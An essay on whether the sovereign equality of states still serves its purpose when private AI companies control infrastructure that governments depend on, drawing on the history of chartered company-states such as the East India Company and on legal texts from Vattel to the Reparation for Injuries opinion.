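# Private AI companies with state-scale power and the sovereign equality of states

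## What sovereign equality protects and why private AI power challenges it

Sovereign equality is the rule of international law that all states have the same legal standing, whatever their size, wealth or power. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, as does India, with more than 1.4 billion. The rule is the first principle listed in Article 2 of the United Nations Charter (1945), which bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of all its members. Companies have no comparable standing, but a few now build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and run computing facilities that many governments rely on. It is now fair to ask whether equality among states still serves the purpose that lawyers and diplomats designed it for.

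### Equal standing and unequal power

The best-known statement of sovereign equality comes from the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, who argued in *The Law of Nations* (1758) by analogy with persons. Human beings are naturally equal and have the same basic rights and obligations. Nations consist of human beings, and since no government stands above them, they live together as free persons would in a state of nature. Nations are therefore equal too, whatever their strength. "A dwarf is as much a man as a giant", Vattel wrote, and a small republic is as fully sovereign as the most powerful kingdom. He concluded that whatever is lawful for one nation is lawful for every other. He also held that each nation judges for itself what its duties require, so others may compel it only where they hold a definite right against it. He valued this independence because a state needs it to meet its duties to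 its own citizens and to govern itself in the way that suits its circumstances.

In practice, the principle applied to European states. In *Sovereign Equality*, a history of the principle, Koskenniemi and Kari (2020) point out that few lawyers of Vattel's century wrote much about the rest of the world, and that the great powers of the next century ran European affairs and took colonies with little regard for the equality of nations. As late as 1919, the delegates drafting the Covenant of the League of Nations could not agree on even a weakened Japanese clause endorsing the principle. The 1945 UN Charter was the first founding text of a world organisation to adopt it, and the principle extended to most of the world's peoples only as the colonies became independent.

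The fullest official definition dates from that period. In the Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970, the United Nations General Assembly listed six elements of sovereign equality:

- states are equal in law;
- each has the rights that come with full sovereignty;
- each must respect the legal personality of the others;
- the territorial integrity and political independence of a state are inviolable;
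- each may freely choose its political, social, economic and cultural system;
- each must carry out its international obligations in good faith and live in peace with the rest.

All of this holds "notwithstanding differences of an economic, social, political or other nature", but it does nothing to reduce those differences. As Koskenniemi and Kari recount, many of the newly independent states also pressed for a right of every state to dispose freely of its national wealth and natural resources. The drafting committee accepted the idea in principle but could not agree on wording, so the clause was dropped. The equality that remained is equality of legal standing, which is compatible with very large inequalities of power.

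The UN Charter itself makes an exception to the equal standing of states. Articles 23 and 27 give five states (China, France, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) permanent seats on the Security Council and the legal privilege of vetoing any decision that is not procedural. Smaller states objected at the time. The Dutch government warned in January 1945 that the plan would legalise an inferiority that had until then existed only in fact, and Turkey wanted the General Assembly to have the last word on peace and security. According to Koskenniemi and Kari, the smaller states gave way because the great powers would not have joined otherwise. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund departed further from equality by tying each member's votes to its financial contribution.

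### The four protections

Sovereign equality gives a state four protections: it has no legal superior, it takes on obligations only by consent, it has authority over its own territory, and it has its own voice and standing. Other groupings are possible, but this one separates protections that private power might affect differently.

Sovereign equality means that no state is the legal superior of another. The plainest example is state immunity, under which one country's courts may not try another country for its sovereign acts. In the 2000s, Italian courts allowed victims of Nazi forced labour and massacres to sue Germany. Germany accepted that the wartime acts were unlawful but argued that Italian judges had no authority to rule on them. In *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, which hears disputes between states, sided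 with Germany and derived immunity from sovereign equality. Many states, including Germany and Italy, no longer claim or grant immunity for commercial dealings.

**Sovereign equality protects states from obligations they have not consented to.** As Vattel put it, a treaty binds none but the contracting parties. Likewise, under Article 36 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the Court can decide a case against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction, whether for the one dispute, through a treaty, or by a standing declaration. However, consent can be rather weak. A new state inherits customary law it had no part in making, and by joining the UN it agrees in advance to carry out Security Council decisions it may later dislike.

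**Authority over territory.** A state makes and enforces the law for people and events inside its borders. Article 2(4) of the Charter protects that authority by forbidding members to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The 1970 Declaration also forbids states to use economic, political or other measures to coerce another state into subordinating the exercise of its sovereign rights. Lawyers dispute how much economic pressure this rule covers. A state's territorial authority can also conflict with another state's immunity. Many of the crimes in the German case took place in Italy, and the Court acknowledged that immunity may depart from the territorial sovereignty of the state that has to grant it.

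Sovereign equality gives states a voice and legal standing. Each UN member has one vote in the General Assembly under Article 18 of the Charter, and under Article 34 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, "only states may be parties in cases before the Court". For a small country, access to the Court can matter more than the vote. In 1989 Nauru sued Australia there over damage from phosphate mining on the island, which Australia had administered before independence. Australia was far more powerful but had to answer as an equal party, and it settled in 1993.

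### What a company lacks

A subject of international law is an entity that can itself hold rights or duties under international law and act on them. States are the original subjects, though not the only ones. After gunmen killed a UN mediator in Jerusalem in 1948, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring its own claim against a state responsible for harm to its staff. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the Court answered that it could, because of the functions and rights that states had conferred on the organisation. The Court added that this did not make the UN a state. International personality, the status of being a subject of international law, therefore comes in degrees, and an entity has as much of it as states choose to confer.

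States have given companies little standing in international law. A private company has no sovereign immunity, so courts can try it in any country where it operates. It has no vote at the UN, because membership is open only to states. It cannot be a party at the International Court of Justice, and if a foreign government wrongs it, the usual remedy there is for the state where it is incorporated or based to take up the claim. Investment law is the large exception, because it lets a company hold some international rights directly and enforce them against a government. Koskenniemi and Kari trace how a 1966 convention under the World Bank, together with investment treaties from 1969 onwards, allowed foreign investors to take the states where they operate to binding arbitration.

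A private AI company with state-scale power has far fewer duties than a state. Suppose a government threatened to cut another country's hospitals off from a cloud computing service unless that country repealed a tax. The threat would at least raise a question under the 1970 rule against coercion. If the company that owns the service made the same threat on its own account, it might breach a contract or the host state's law, but not the coercion rule, which is addressed to states. Even if the company's home government had encouraged the threat, only that government could be in breach of the rule.

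Recent diplomacy on technology follows the same pattern. Simon Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, points to the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital technology and AI that UN members adopted in 2024. The states committed to making their technology laws comply with international law, including human rights law, but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect international human rights and principles.

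### Who controls frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. These models can write software, analyse documents, carry out research and work through long tasks with little supervision. AI infrastructure means the chips, data centres, cloud services and model access needed to build or use them. Different kinds of company control different layers of this infrastructure, though some, such as Google, work at several. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power from data centres around the world. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the models and decide who may use them and for what.

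Governments built the first nuclear weapons and ran the first space programmes. The machine-learning work behind systems like ChatGPT also began with public money, in universities, but it quickly moved out of them, as Chesterman (2025) describes in *Silicon Sovereigns*. By 2022, companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked. In 2021 the US government put $1.5 billion into academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent about as much on its subsidiary DeepMind alone. Chesterman therefore thinks the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, not between East and West or North and South.

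In his later essay, Chesterman is more careful about what powers states have kept. He notes that the United States has used export controls to decide who can buy advanced chips, and that states can still regulate markets and the firms themselves. States use these powers erratically. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of certain advanced models, the learned numbers that make a model work, but the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. A small number of firms, concentrated in a few countries, largely decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. A state that relies on frontier AI or AI infrastructure controlled from abroad (a "dependent state") usually has no such export controls or firms of its own.

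### The challenge, stated as an argument

The case against sovereign equality under these conditions has four premises:

1. Sovereign equality exists to keep political communities from being subjected to superior power.
2. It works by binding the powerful, and the people who built it assumed that the powerful would be states.
3. Some companies now hold power over states comparable to the power that strong states have long held over weak ones.
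4. International law does not bind those companies as it binds states.

The conclusion is that sovereign equality loses its point.

Premise 1 is a claim about the purpose of sovereign equality, and it has good textual support. Koskenniemi and Kari explain sovereignty as not being subordinate to another entity, and equality as the sharing of that status by all sovereigns. The 1970 Declaration condemns the subjection of peoples to "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation" without specifying that the dominating party must be a state. But Koskenniemi and Kari also describe a purpose other than protection from superiors, which is to let nations live together when none of them can prove its moral convictions to the rest. Someone who thinks this is the main purpose will find premise 1 too narrow, regardless of their view of AI companies.

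The assumption in premise 2 appears throughout the sources. Vattel's giant is a kingdom. The small delegations of 1945 worried about the great powers, and the duties that resulted from their bargaining fall on "Members" and "States". Such a scheme could leave out companies without anyone noticing a gap, as long as governments held the kinds of power that mattered.

Most of the factual dispute is over premise 3, especially the word "comparable". Chesterman compares today's technology companies with the English East India Company, which had its own army. He grants that they may lack its economic and military weight, but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. The comparison therefore has to rest on a narrower power than conquest, the ability to withdraw, degrade or change the terms of a service that a government cannot readily replace. How many governments depend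 on a company in this way, and for which services, is an empirical question.

Premise 4 concerns only companies' international duties. Companies still answer to the domestic law of their home state and of every host state. The premise matters most where domestic law is hard to enforce. A small country can pass whatever laws it likes, but if the company has no staff, servers or assets there, a fine may be hard to collect, and a ban would cut off a service the country needs.

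The argument concludes only that sovereign equality can remain valid, and states can obey it fully, after it has stopped serving the purpose that justified it. Nauru would keep its vote, its immunity and its right to sue Australia, but none of these would help it against a foreign company that decided to switch off the software its ministries run on.

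## Chartered trading companies as rulers, 1600–1923

The English East India Company, a private company, defeated the ruler of Bengal shortly before Vattel published his account of equal nations in 1758. It was one of several "company-states", chartered companies that had governing powers such as making war, signing treaties and collecting taxes. These companies handled much of Europe's contact with Asia, Africa and North America from the early seventeenth century to the mid-nineteenth. Governments eventually took back the companies' governing powers, which helps explain why the drafters of the UN Charter could assume in 1945 that only states would hold them.

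### What a charter granted

A charter was a grant from a monarch or legislature that created a company and listed its powers. Early modern governments wanted the profits of trade with Asia but had too little money and too few officials to conduct that trade themselves. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, describe a bargain in which private investors put up the capital and took the risk in return for a monopoly, which cost the ruler's treasury little. The voyage to Asia took about five months, so a company also needed authority to negotiate, fight and punish without waiting for instructions.

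The Dutch East India Company received most of that authority at once, in 1602, from the States General, the assembly that governed the Dutch Republic. *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (Reynders, 2009) gives the terms in English. The charter merged rival firms from several Dutch ports and barred all other Dutch traders from sailing east of the Cape of Good Hope or through the Strait of Magellan for 21 years, on pain of losing ship and cargo. There, the company could make agreements with local rulers, build forts, appoint governors, keep soldiers and install judges. These powers depended on one another, because merchants needed a safe place to store goods, a fort needed a garrison and usually a local ruler's consent, and a settlement of soldiers and merchants needed a court.

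The States General kept some control over the company. The company made agreements with Asian rulers in the States General's name, its governors and judges swore loyalty to both bodies, and its fleet commanders had to report to the States General on their return. But the States General could not use the company's ships, cannon or ammunition without the company's consent. The charter's clauses on Asia do not grant the power to coin money or levy taxes there, though Phillips and Sharman count both among the usual powers of company-states.

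The English company acquired its powers over several decades. Elizabeth I's charter of 1600 gave it a monopoly on English trade with the East Indies and let it make laws and punish offenders, provided the laws did not conflict with England's. According to *Founding of the English East India Company and early settlements*, the grant ran for 15 years, and the Crown could end it on two years' notice if it proved harmful to the state.

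Accounts differ on whether this first charter allowed the company to wage war. *Charter of the East India Company*, an annotated text, contrasts it with the Dutch charter, which explicitly granted powers of war and diplomacy. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, reads it as permitting war with the Crown's own ships. William Dalrymple, who has written four books on the company, says in an August 2026 essay that it could wage war from the start. DT Next republished the essay as *How the World's Most Powerful Company Was Dismantled*.

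Later grants settled the matter:

- In 1657 Oliver Cromwell gave the company permanent capital, so that investors' money stayed in the business after each voyage.
- From 1661 it could raise its own forces, appoint their commanders and make peace with non-Christian rulers.
- In 1669 the Crown handed it Bombay, in the first of its charters to use the word "sovereignty".
- From 1677 it could mint money.

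The English East India Company got its most valuable power, the right to tax Bengal, from the Mughal emperor rather than from England. He granted it in 1765, when his dynasty, which had once ruled most of India, had little real power.

### Vassals, partners and overlords

For its first century and a half, the English company could not have dictated terms to the Mughals. The emperor had more than 100 million subjects and hundreds of thousands of cavalry. The historian Linda Colley, reviewing Phillips and Sharman's *Outsourcing Empire* for the London Review of Books, notes that before 1750 the company rarely had more than a thousand troops in India. One early agent hoped to do business "with a great deal of submission and not much charge". From 1615 the company was formally subordinate to the emperor, and it traded under a *farman*, an imperial authorisation.

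Phillips and Sharman think this flexibility was a commercial advantage. An ambassador who knelt to a foreign ruler compromised his king's dignity. A company did not directly represent its king, so its agents could be supplicants at one court, partners at another and overlords at a third. A rule that all parties meet as equals would have hindered them. Submission to the Mughals also gave the English East India Company some freedom from London. Its directors told their staff to obtain farmans in the company's name rather than the English nation's, so that the company, not the Crown, would have jurisdiction in Asia.

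How a company behaved depended largely on the strength of the ruler it faced. In Japan, the Dutch company agreed to stay within a small outpost at Dejima, off Nagasaki, but it exterminated the inhabitants of the Banda Islands, in present-day Indonesia. The kingdom of Dahomey, in what is now Benin, threw England's Royal African Company out of its fort at Whydah in 1727. The Hudson's Bay Company, which nominally governed a vast part of Canada, relied on Cree and other indigenous hunters for its furs. When the Mughal empire began to break up in the eighteenth century, the English company deferred to it less and relied more on its own army, although it still called itself the emperor's vassal for decades.

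### From Plassey to the Crown's takeover, 1757–1858

In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, attacked the company's base at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured the city for the company the following January and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June. Assaf's *Everything old is new again* puts Clive's force at about 3,000 men, some two-thirds of them Indian, and the nawab's at roughly 50,000. Clive had prepared for the battle by promising the throne to the nawab's commander, Mir Jafar, and most of the nawab's army had secretly changed sides before it began. After another victory in 1764, the company obtained from the emperor the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal and the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa.

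Clive wrote in 1765 that the company must "become the Nabobs ourselves in Fact, if not in Name". He wanted to keep a nawab on the throne as a front, because other Europeans might refuse to recognise a trading rival as the ruler of Bengal, and the company would then lose revenue.

Estimates of what the company had gained vary. Srivastava gives a figure of 10 million taxpayers, about twice the population of England. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the company had 20 million subjects, an income of between £5 million and £6 million a year and an army of 50,000. *Reining in Big Tech Corporations* (Watson, 2026) reports tax receipts of more than £20 million in the six years after 1765, or about £3.3 million a year. This is well below Clive's figure, although he may have counted other income.

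In 1767 the East India Company agreed to pay the British state £400,000 a year in exchange for keeping its Bengal revenue, but within a few years it could not pay. Corruption, war costs and the loss of American tea sales to Dutch smugglers had drained its finances. William Dalrymple estimates that a famine had also killed perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people. LSE Review of Books (2020), discussing his book *The Anarchy*, describes how the company kept collecting taxes through the famine to support its share price.

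The directors asked for a bailout in 1772, and the government could hardly refuse. Public credit relied heavily on company stock, and many members of Parliament had a financial interest in the company. Dalrymple says that about 40% of them held shares, while ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that nearly a quarter held stock or drew company pay in the 1770s. The state lent £1.4 million according to Dalrymple, or £1.5 million according to Srivastava. In return, the Regulating Act of 1773 gave Parliament a say in the government of India through a new governor-general, Warren Hastings, who had been one of the company's governors.

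Pitt's India Act of 1784 provided for six government commissioners to supervise the East India Company's rule and prohibited the company from pursuing "schemes of conquest". This supervision gave Britain more control over the company but did not protect Indian rulers from it, and the conquests continued. By 1803 the company had about 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British Army, and by 1815 it had a quarter of a million. It eventually ruled about a fifth of the world's population.

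Parliament opened the East India Company's trade with India to other British merchants in 1813. In 1833 it ended all the company's trading, after which the company only governed. The Crown took over its territory and army in 1858, following the Indian uprising of 1857, and the company dissolved in 1874.

The available figures do not support the claim, common in popular accounts, that the East India Company once controlled half of world trade. Srivastava gives England's share of Asian trade as a quarter in 1650, a third in 1780 and two-thirds in 1820, though the 1820 share includes merchants who did not belong to the company. Dalrymple says that in the 1820s the company controlled about three-quarters of the tonnage moving between Europe and Asia. Both sets of figures cover only one branch of world trade.

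### When the company began to call itself sovereign

The historian Philip Stern coined the term "company-state" to challenge the idea that the English East India Company was a business until the Battle of Plassey and an empire afterwards. He found that the company already thought and acted as a government in the seventeenth century. In the 1680s its directors held that the sovereignty of Crown and Parliament stopped at the borders of England and Wales. In 1689 they told their officials in Bombay that revenue would "make us a nation" in India.

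Srivastava asked the narrower question of when the company began to claim sovereignty as its own rather than as a power delegated by the Crown. She worked through the records of all 16,740 meetings of its directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795, which the British Library had only recently allowed researchers to photograph. The use of the word "sovereignty" was not yet settled, and the directors usually spoke of the company's "rights", so she looked for claims to rights and counted how often the subject was on the agenda of directors' meetings between 1750 and 1775.

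The count rises around peace agreements with the French and Dutch companies and again after the grant of the diwani, and it peaks in 1773, when Parliament was debating the Regulating Act. Srivastava argues that peace talks forced the company to state what it owned and by what authority. The company also changed how it worded its claims. In 1698 the directors petitioned Parliament to protect their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but in the dispute over the bailout they spoke only of rights. When Clive called the company "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country" before Parliament in 1769, he did not mention any grant from the Crown. Srivastava therefore dates the change to the years after the conquest of Bengal.

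Her second finding is that the British state could not easily stay vague about who held sovereignty once a company in London claimed it in its own right. Until then, English practice had tolerated what historians call layered sovereignty, in which several bodies shared governing powers without a clear ranking among them. In 1773 Parliament resolved that the company's territories and its "military and civil powers" belonged by right to the state. The directors replied that they would rather go without the loan than accept its terms, and the prime minister, Lord North, chose not to press the question of who owned Bengal.

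The question came up again in Parliament's impeachment trial of Hastings, which ran from 1788 to 1795. Hastings had written that the company's rights over Benares, a territory in northern India, came from Mughal law and custom, not from any British Act. Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution, answered that no legitimate government could hand over absolute sovereignty, and that the company was at most "a subordinate sovereign power". The House of Lords acquitted Hastings, but Burke's view of sovereignty prevailed in the following decades.

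Srivastava's records are good evidence of what the directors claimed, but weaker evidence of why Parliament acted. The 1773 peak came when Parliament was threatening to take over the company's appointments, and any corporation in that position would have insisted on its rights. The directors' petition also still appealed to the charter. Famine, corruption and insolvency would have given Parliament reason enough to intervene. Srivastava accepts that misrule mattered and argues only that it was not the whole cause. That seems right, because Parliament also passed a resolution on who was sovereign, which a lender setting conditions for a rescue would not normally do.

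While Parliament was asserting its authority over the company, an English court treated the company as a sovereign power. In a case reported in 1791, the Nabob of the Carnatic, a ruler in south-eastern India, sued the company in the Court of Chancery. The company had taken possession of part of his territory as security for a loan, and he wanted an account of the rents and profits. The company argued that the dispute arose from a treaty between two independent sovereigns, so English judges had no jurisdiction. The court eventually dismissed the claim on that ground. Assaf quotes the law report's description of the company's power as "in fact that of a state".

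The company agreed that the Nabob was its sovereign equal, and he lost his case because of it. The company could claim the immunity of a state against an Indian ruler, even though it was a subject that had to answer to Parliament for its conduct. A modern technology company could not use that defence because it has no sovereign immunity.

### Why company-states rose and disappeared

Phillips and Sharman compare several company-states and attribute their success to practical advantages. A company with its own ships and soldiers did not have to buy protection. Permanent capital let it survive a lost fleet or a collapse in the price of pepper. It could also keep distant employees fairly loyal, for instance by letting them trade on their own account. Portugal ran its Asian trade through royal officials on three-year terms and did much worse, since many of these officials spent their terms enriching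 themselves. French kings tried to copy the Dutch and English model but would not give up control. They broke so many promises to investors that nobles could settle fines by buying company shares.

These advantages depended on weak governments and fairly cheap wars, and by the late eighteenth century neither condition held. European wars had spread to Asia and required much larger armies. Companies turned from trade to taxing conquered populations, but governing them often cost more than it brought in. The Dutch East India Company was bankrupt by 1800. Meanwhile, European states had built professional administrations that could rule overseas territories directly. The Hudson's Bay Company gave up its governing powers in 1870 and carried on as an ordinary business.

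This account covers more cases than Srivastava's, because the Dutch companies failed for lack of money, without a comparable dispute over who was sovereign. But cost alone does not explain why Britain came to treat governing powers as properly belonging only to states, and Srivastava's evidence helps explain that change.

In the 1880s, after the East India Company had ended, several European governments again issued charters to companies to obtain colonies cheaply. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, used companies in Africa and the Pacific, but most soon failed. Colley tells of a former vice-admiral who took charge of the German New Guinea Company and was offended when naval officers would not salute an employee of a private firm.

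The British South Africa Company, founded by Cecil Rhodes under a royal charter of 1889, lasted longer but lost money. It governed Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, until 1923, when Britain annexed the territory and gave its white settlers self-government. The Crown took over Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, the next year. By then lawyers were reinterpreting the companies' history as the history of states, and in the Island of Palmas award of 1928 an arbitrator counted the Dutch East India Company's treaties as acts of the Netherlands.

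### How AI companies compare

| Feature | English East India Company | Leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Grant of power | Charters and Mughal grants that conferred specific governing powers | Ordinary incorporation, with no governing powers |
| Force | An army of about 200,000 by 1803 | No armies, but contracts with armed forces |
| Territory | Trading posts, then Bengal and eventually most of India | Offices and data centres under the law of the host state |
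| Taxation | Compulsory land taxes from 1765 | None; income from customers and investors |
| Infrastructure | Forts, ports and much of the shipping between Europe and Asia | Chips, data centres, cloud services and AI models |
| Home state | Needed it for charters, naval help and the loan of 1773 | Need it for export permission, contracts and diplomatic support |

People who draw the analogy often begin with size. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, drew it in February 2026 after Google's parent company, Alphabet, borrowed $32 billion within 24 hours, as Business Today reported in *Bigger than nations* (2026). Dalrymple observes that Nvidia's market value, at over $5 trillion, roughly equals Germany's gross domestic product. That comparison is weaker than it sounds because a company's market value is what investors would pay for all its future profits, while gross domestic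 product is what a country produces in one year.

Infrastructure is a better basis for the comparison. In its 1683–84 lawsuit against Thomas Sandys, an unlicensed trader, the East India Company argued that English trade with Asia was possible only because the company maintained the forts and diplomatic relations everyone depended on. Watson similarly describes today's large technology platforms as selling in a market while owning its infrastructure and writing the rules for everyone else who uses it.

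Watson also thinks that a charter differs less from modern incorporation than it seems to. The state still gives every company a legal personality, a potentially endless life and capital that shareholders cannot withdraw at will, which together allow a firm to outgrow its makers. But incorporation does not include the right to rule anyone, and governments now rarely grant that right. In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed letting technology firms with enough land and a $1 billion investment levy taxes and set up courts. He met immediate opposition and soon backed down, as Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025) recount in *Oligarchic sovereignty*.

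The sharpest disagreement is over whether a company needs its own military to act as an independent power. Phillips and Sharman end *Outsourcing Empire* by arguing that companies no longer act as independent powers in international politics, since none has its own aircraft carriers or fighter squadrons. Colley replies that a company such as the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei may not need them if its technology lets it control or subvert other people's weapons. Dalrymple makes a similar point about Elon Musk, who in 2022 declined to enable his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for Ukrainian forces.

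A firm that can disable an army's communications has a kind of military power, but a much narrower kind than that of the East India Company, which could send troops into a province and collect taxes from people who had never dealt with it. An AI company can withhold or degrade what it supplies, but it cannot force a government that stops using its products to pay for them.

The analogy between chartered companies and AI companies is weakest in their relationship to the home state. The East India Company's directors waited about ten months for a reply from India, and Parliament learned of wars long after they had begun. The US government can reach an American AI company the same day. Taggart and Schindler, in their part of *Oligarchic sovereignty*, argue that rivalry between the United States and China has made technology firms more instruments of national strategy than independent powers.

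Dalrymple's own examples also show governments acting against powerful companies. When the AI developer Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, the US president ordered federal agencies to stop using them and the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk", after which Anthropic sued. In 2020, Chinese authorities stopped Ant Group's record stock-market flotation two days before trading was due to begin, after its founder had criticised financial regulators.

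Companies and their owners can also influence the states that govern them. Atal, in the introduction to *Oligarchic sovereignty*, counts nearly $400 million in donations from technology magnates to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign and argues that they exercise power by capturing the state. The East India Company did much the same through its shareholders in Parliament.

The closest match for a leading AI company is probably the East India Company before the Battle of Plassey, when it controlled a valuable route but ruled few people. But the Mughal emperor would have lost little by expelling the company, whereas a dependent state may have no substitute for the AI services it buys. That would leave the state in a weaker bargaining position than the emperor's, although the AI company has no army.

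Dependent states also have little reason to be reassured by how company rule ended. In 1858 the Crown took over the company's territory and army, and Indians did not regain self-government for another 89 years. Dalrymple takes this takeover as proof that states can master corporations, and for Britain it was, but he acknowledges that the exploitation of India continued much as before. If the United States brought its AI companies firmly under control, other countries would still depend on the same systems, but a government would control them instead of a company.

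## How international law came to see companies only through states, 1870–1970

Once governments had taken over the chartered companies' territories, lawyers had to explain what those companies had been. They settled on the view that a company-state had used powers delegated by a state, and that an ordinary company had no status of its own in international law. Between about 1870 and 1970, textbook writers, arbitrators and judges built this view into the rules on who can make a treaty, who can bring an international claim and who has to answer one.

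### States as the members of international law

Vattel had derived the equality of nations from natural law, which he thought reason could discover. Most lawyers of the later nineteenth century held instead that a rule bound states because states had consented to it, by treaty or through long practice. Lassa Oppenheim, a German-born jurist whose *International Law* (1905) became a standard English textbook, concluded that because international law rested on the common consent of states, only states were its subjects. A treaty might benefit a merchant, but the right to enforce it belonged to the merchant's state.

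This theory did not specify whose consent counted. European and American lawyers wrote of a "family of nations" that a newcomer could join only if the existing members recognised it. Most of the Asian and African rulers who had signed agreements with the companies did not qualify, although they had territory, subjects and a government.

In the early 1880s, agents of a private association controlled by King Leopold II of Belgium made hundreds of agreements with chiefs in the Congo basin. The English jurist Travers Twiss argued that a private body could acquire sovereign rights in this way. In 1884 and 1885, the United States and the European powers recognised the association's flag as that of a friendly state, and the association became the Congo Free State. Because these governments treated the association as a state, they preserved the rule that only states could be members of the international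 legal community.

### The Island of Palmas award, 1928

Palmas, or Miangas, is a small island about halfway between Mindanao in the Philippines and the nearest islands of the Dutch East Indies. In January 1906 Leonard Wood, the American general who governed the southern Philippine province of Moro, landed there and was surprised to find the Dutch flag flying on the beach. The United States believed that Spain had ceded the island to it with the rest of the Philippines in 1898. After almost 19 years of correspondence, the United States and the Netherlands referred the question to a single arbitrator, the Swiss jurist Max Huber. His award appears in the Reports of International Arbitral Awards as *Island of Palmas case* (1928).

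The United States argued that Spain had discovered Palmas, that a treaty of 1648 had confirmed Spain's title, and that the island belonged geographically to the Philippines. The Netherlands relied on a series of contracts, beginning in 1677, between the Dutch East India Company and the princes of Sangi, an island to the south. Under these contracts a prince held his lands as a fief of the company. The 1677 contract obliged him to keep out other foreigners, especially Spaniards, and to allow no religion except Reformed Protestantism. The Dutch state later renewed the contracts in its own name, and by 1885 the prince could have no direct relations with foreign powers.

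The United States objected that a trading company could not validly have acted for the Netherlands under international law. Huber replied that from the end of the sixteenth century until the nineteenth, states had given such companies public powers to acquire and govern colonies. The Dutch charter of 1602 let the company make political agreements, and other powers had accepted the practice. In the Treaty of Münster of 1648, for example, Spain extended its peace with the Dutch to the rulers and peoples with whom the Dutch companies had made alliances. He therefore concluded that the company's acts in occupying or colonising the region had to be "entirely assimilated to acts of the Netherlands State itself". But since the company was also a business, he said one had to ask whether each contract was political or merely commercial.

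Huber then denied that the contracts with the princes were treaties. His reason was the status of the princes, whose peoples the powers did not recognise as members of the community of nations. It was not the company's private character, because he applied the same rule to contracts that a state had signed. He saw such a contract as a way of organising a colony internally, with some autonomy for its inhabitants, rather than as an agreement between equals. The contract could still count as a fact, because if the company really exercised the authority that a prince had conceded, its rule over him could support a Dutch claim to his territory against other states.

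Huber therefore looked for evidence of actual authority over Palmas. He found rules on criminal justice from 1701 that reserved the death penalty to the company, a tax table listing 88 islanders at one florin each, and a Dutch coat of arms delivered in 1896. The record had large gaps, and a Dutch official who visited in 1895 believed he was the first colonial officer to go there. But Huber found no Spanish activity on the island. He awarded Palmas to the Netherlands, holding that a continuous and peaceful display of authority outweighed a discovery that nobody had followed up.

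When the Nabob of the Carnatic sued the English East India Company, an English court treated their agreement as a treaty between two sovereigns. Neither side would have had that standing on Huber's reasoning, because he treated the Dutch East India Company as part of the Dutch state and the princes it dealt with as part of the state's colony.

Huber accepted that the Dutch East India Company could create situations that international law recognised, but only with powers that the Netherlands had given it. Some later writers have nevertheless used the company as evidence that businesses can be subjects of international law, though Huber's reasoning gives this reading little support. The list of topics printed above the award in the Reports of International Arbitral Awards includes "Dutch East India Company as subject of international law". *Are Corporations “Subjects” of International Law?*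 (Alvarez, 2011) describes a widely used American casebook that traces companies' role as major actors in international law back to the same firm.

### Kelsen on equality as legal capacity

The Moscow Declaration of 1943, issued by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China, called for a post-war organisation based on the "sovereign equality" of peace-loving states. In *The Principle of Sovereign Equality of States as a Basis for International Organization* (1944), Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who had emigrated to the United States, asked what the phrase could mean.

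Kelsen thought the equality of states was one of capacity, meaning that every state is equally able to acquire rights and take on duties. He argued that states do not all have the same rights and duties, because each has its own treaties, and even under customary law, which applies to states generally, a coastal state has rights and duties that a landlocked state lacks. He also rejected defining equality as having the same rights under the same conditions. Any system of general rules meets that definition, even a very unequal one, because the rules could make size or power one of the conditions.

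Kelsen also took sovereignty to mean only that a state is subject to international law and not to the law of any other state. He therefore saw no conflict between sovereign equality and an international court with compulsory jurisdiction, which he wanted the new organisation to have. The governments that drafted the UN Charter instead kept the requirement that states consent to a court's jurisdiction.

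Capacity in Kelsen's sense comes from the legal order and has nothing to do with strength. In 1944 the largest oil companies had more money than many governments, but this gave them no international capacity. Nothing about a company made such capacity impossible, either. Kelsen accepted that international law could place duties directly on individuals, as he thought the rules against piracy did, and states could have agreed to do the same for companies.

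### The United Nations as a different kind of subject, 1949

The International Court of Justice took a similar view of capacity in *Reparation for Injuries*, when the General Assembly asked whether the UN could bring a claim for harm to its staff. The Court observed that a claim between states is between political bodies that are equal in law and similar in form. The UN was not similar in form to any state, but the Court held that the subjects of a legal system need not all be of the same kind or have the same rights, and that their nature depends on what the community needs.

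The Court then reasoned from the UN's tasks. The UN's members had asked it to keep the peace and promote cooperation on many subjects, which meant sending people into danger. It could not do this work effectively if every claim required 58 or more foreign ministries to act together, so the members must have given it the capacity to bring claims of its own. The Court said that a state has all the rights and duties that international law recognises, while an organisation's rights and duties depend on its purposes and functions, as stated or implied in its founding documents and developed in practice.

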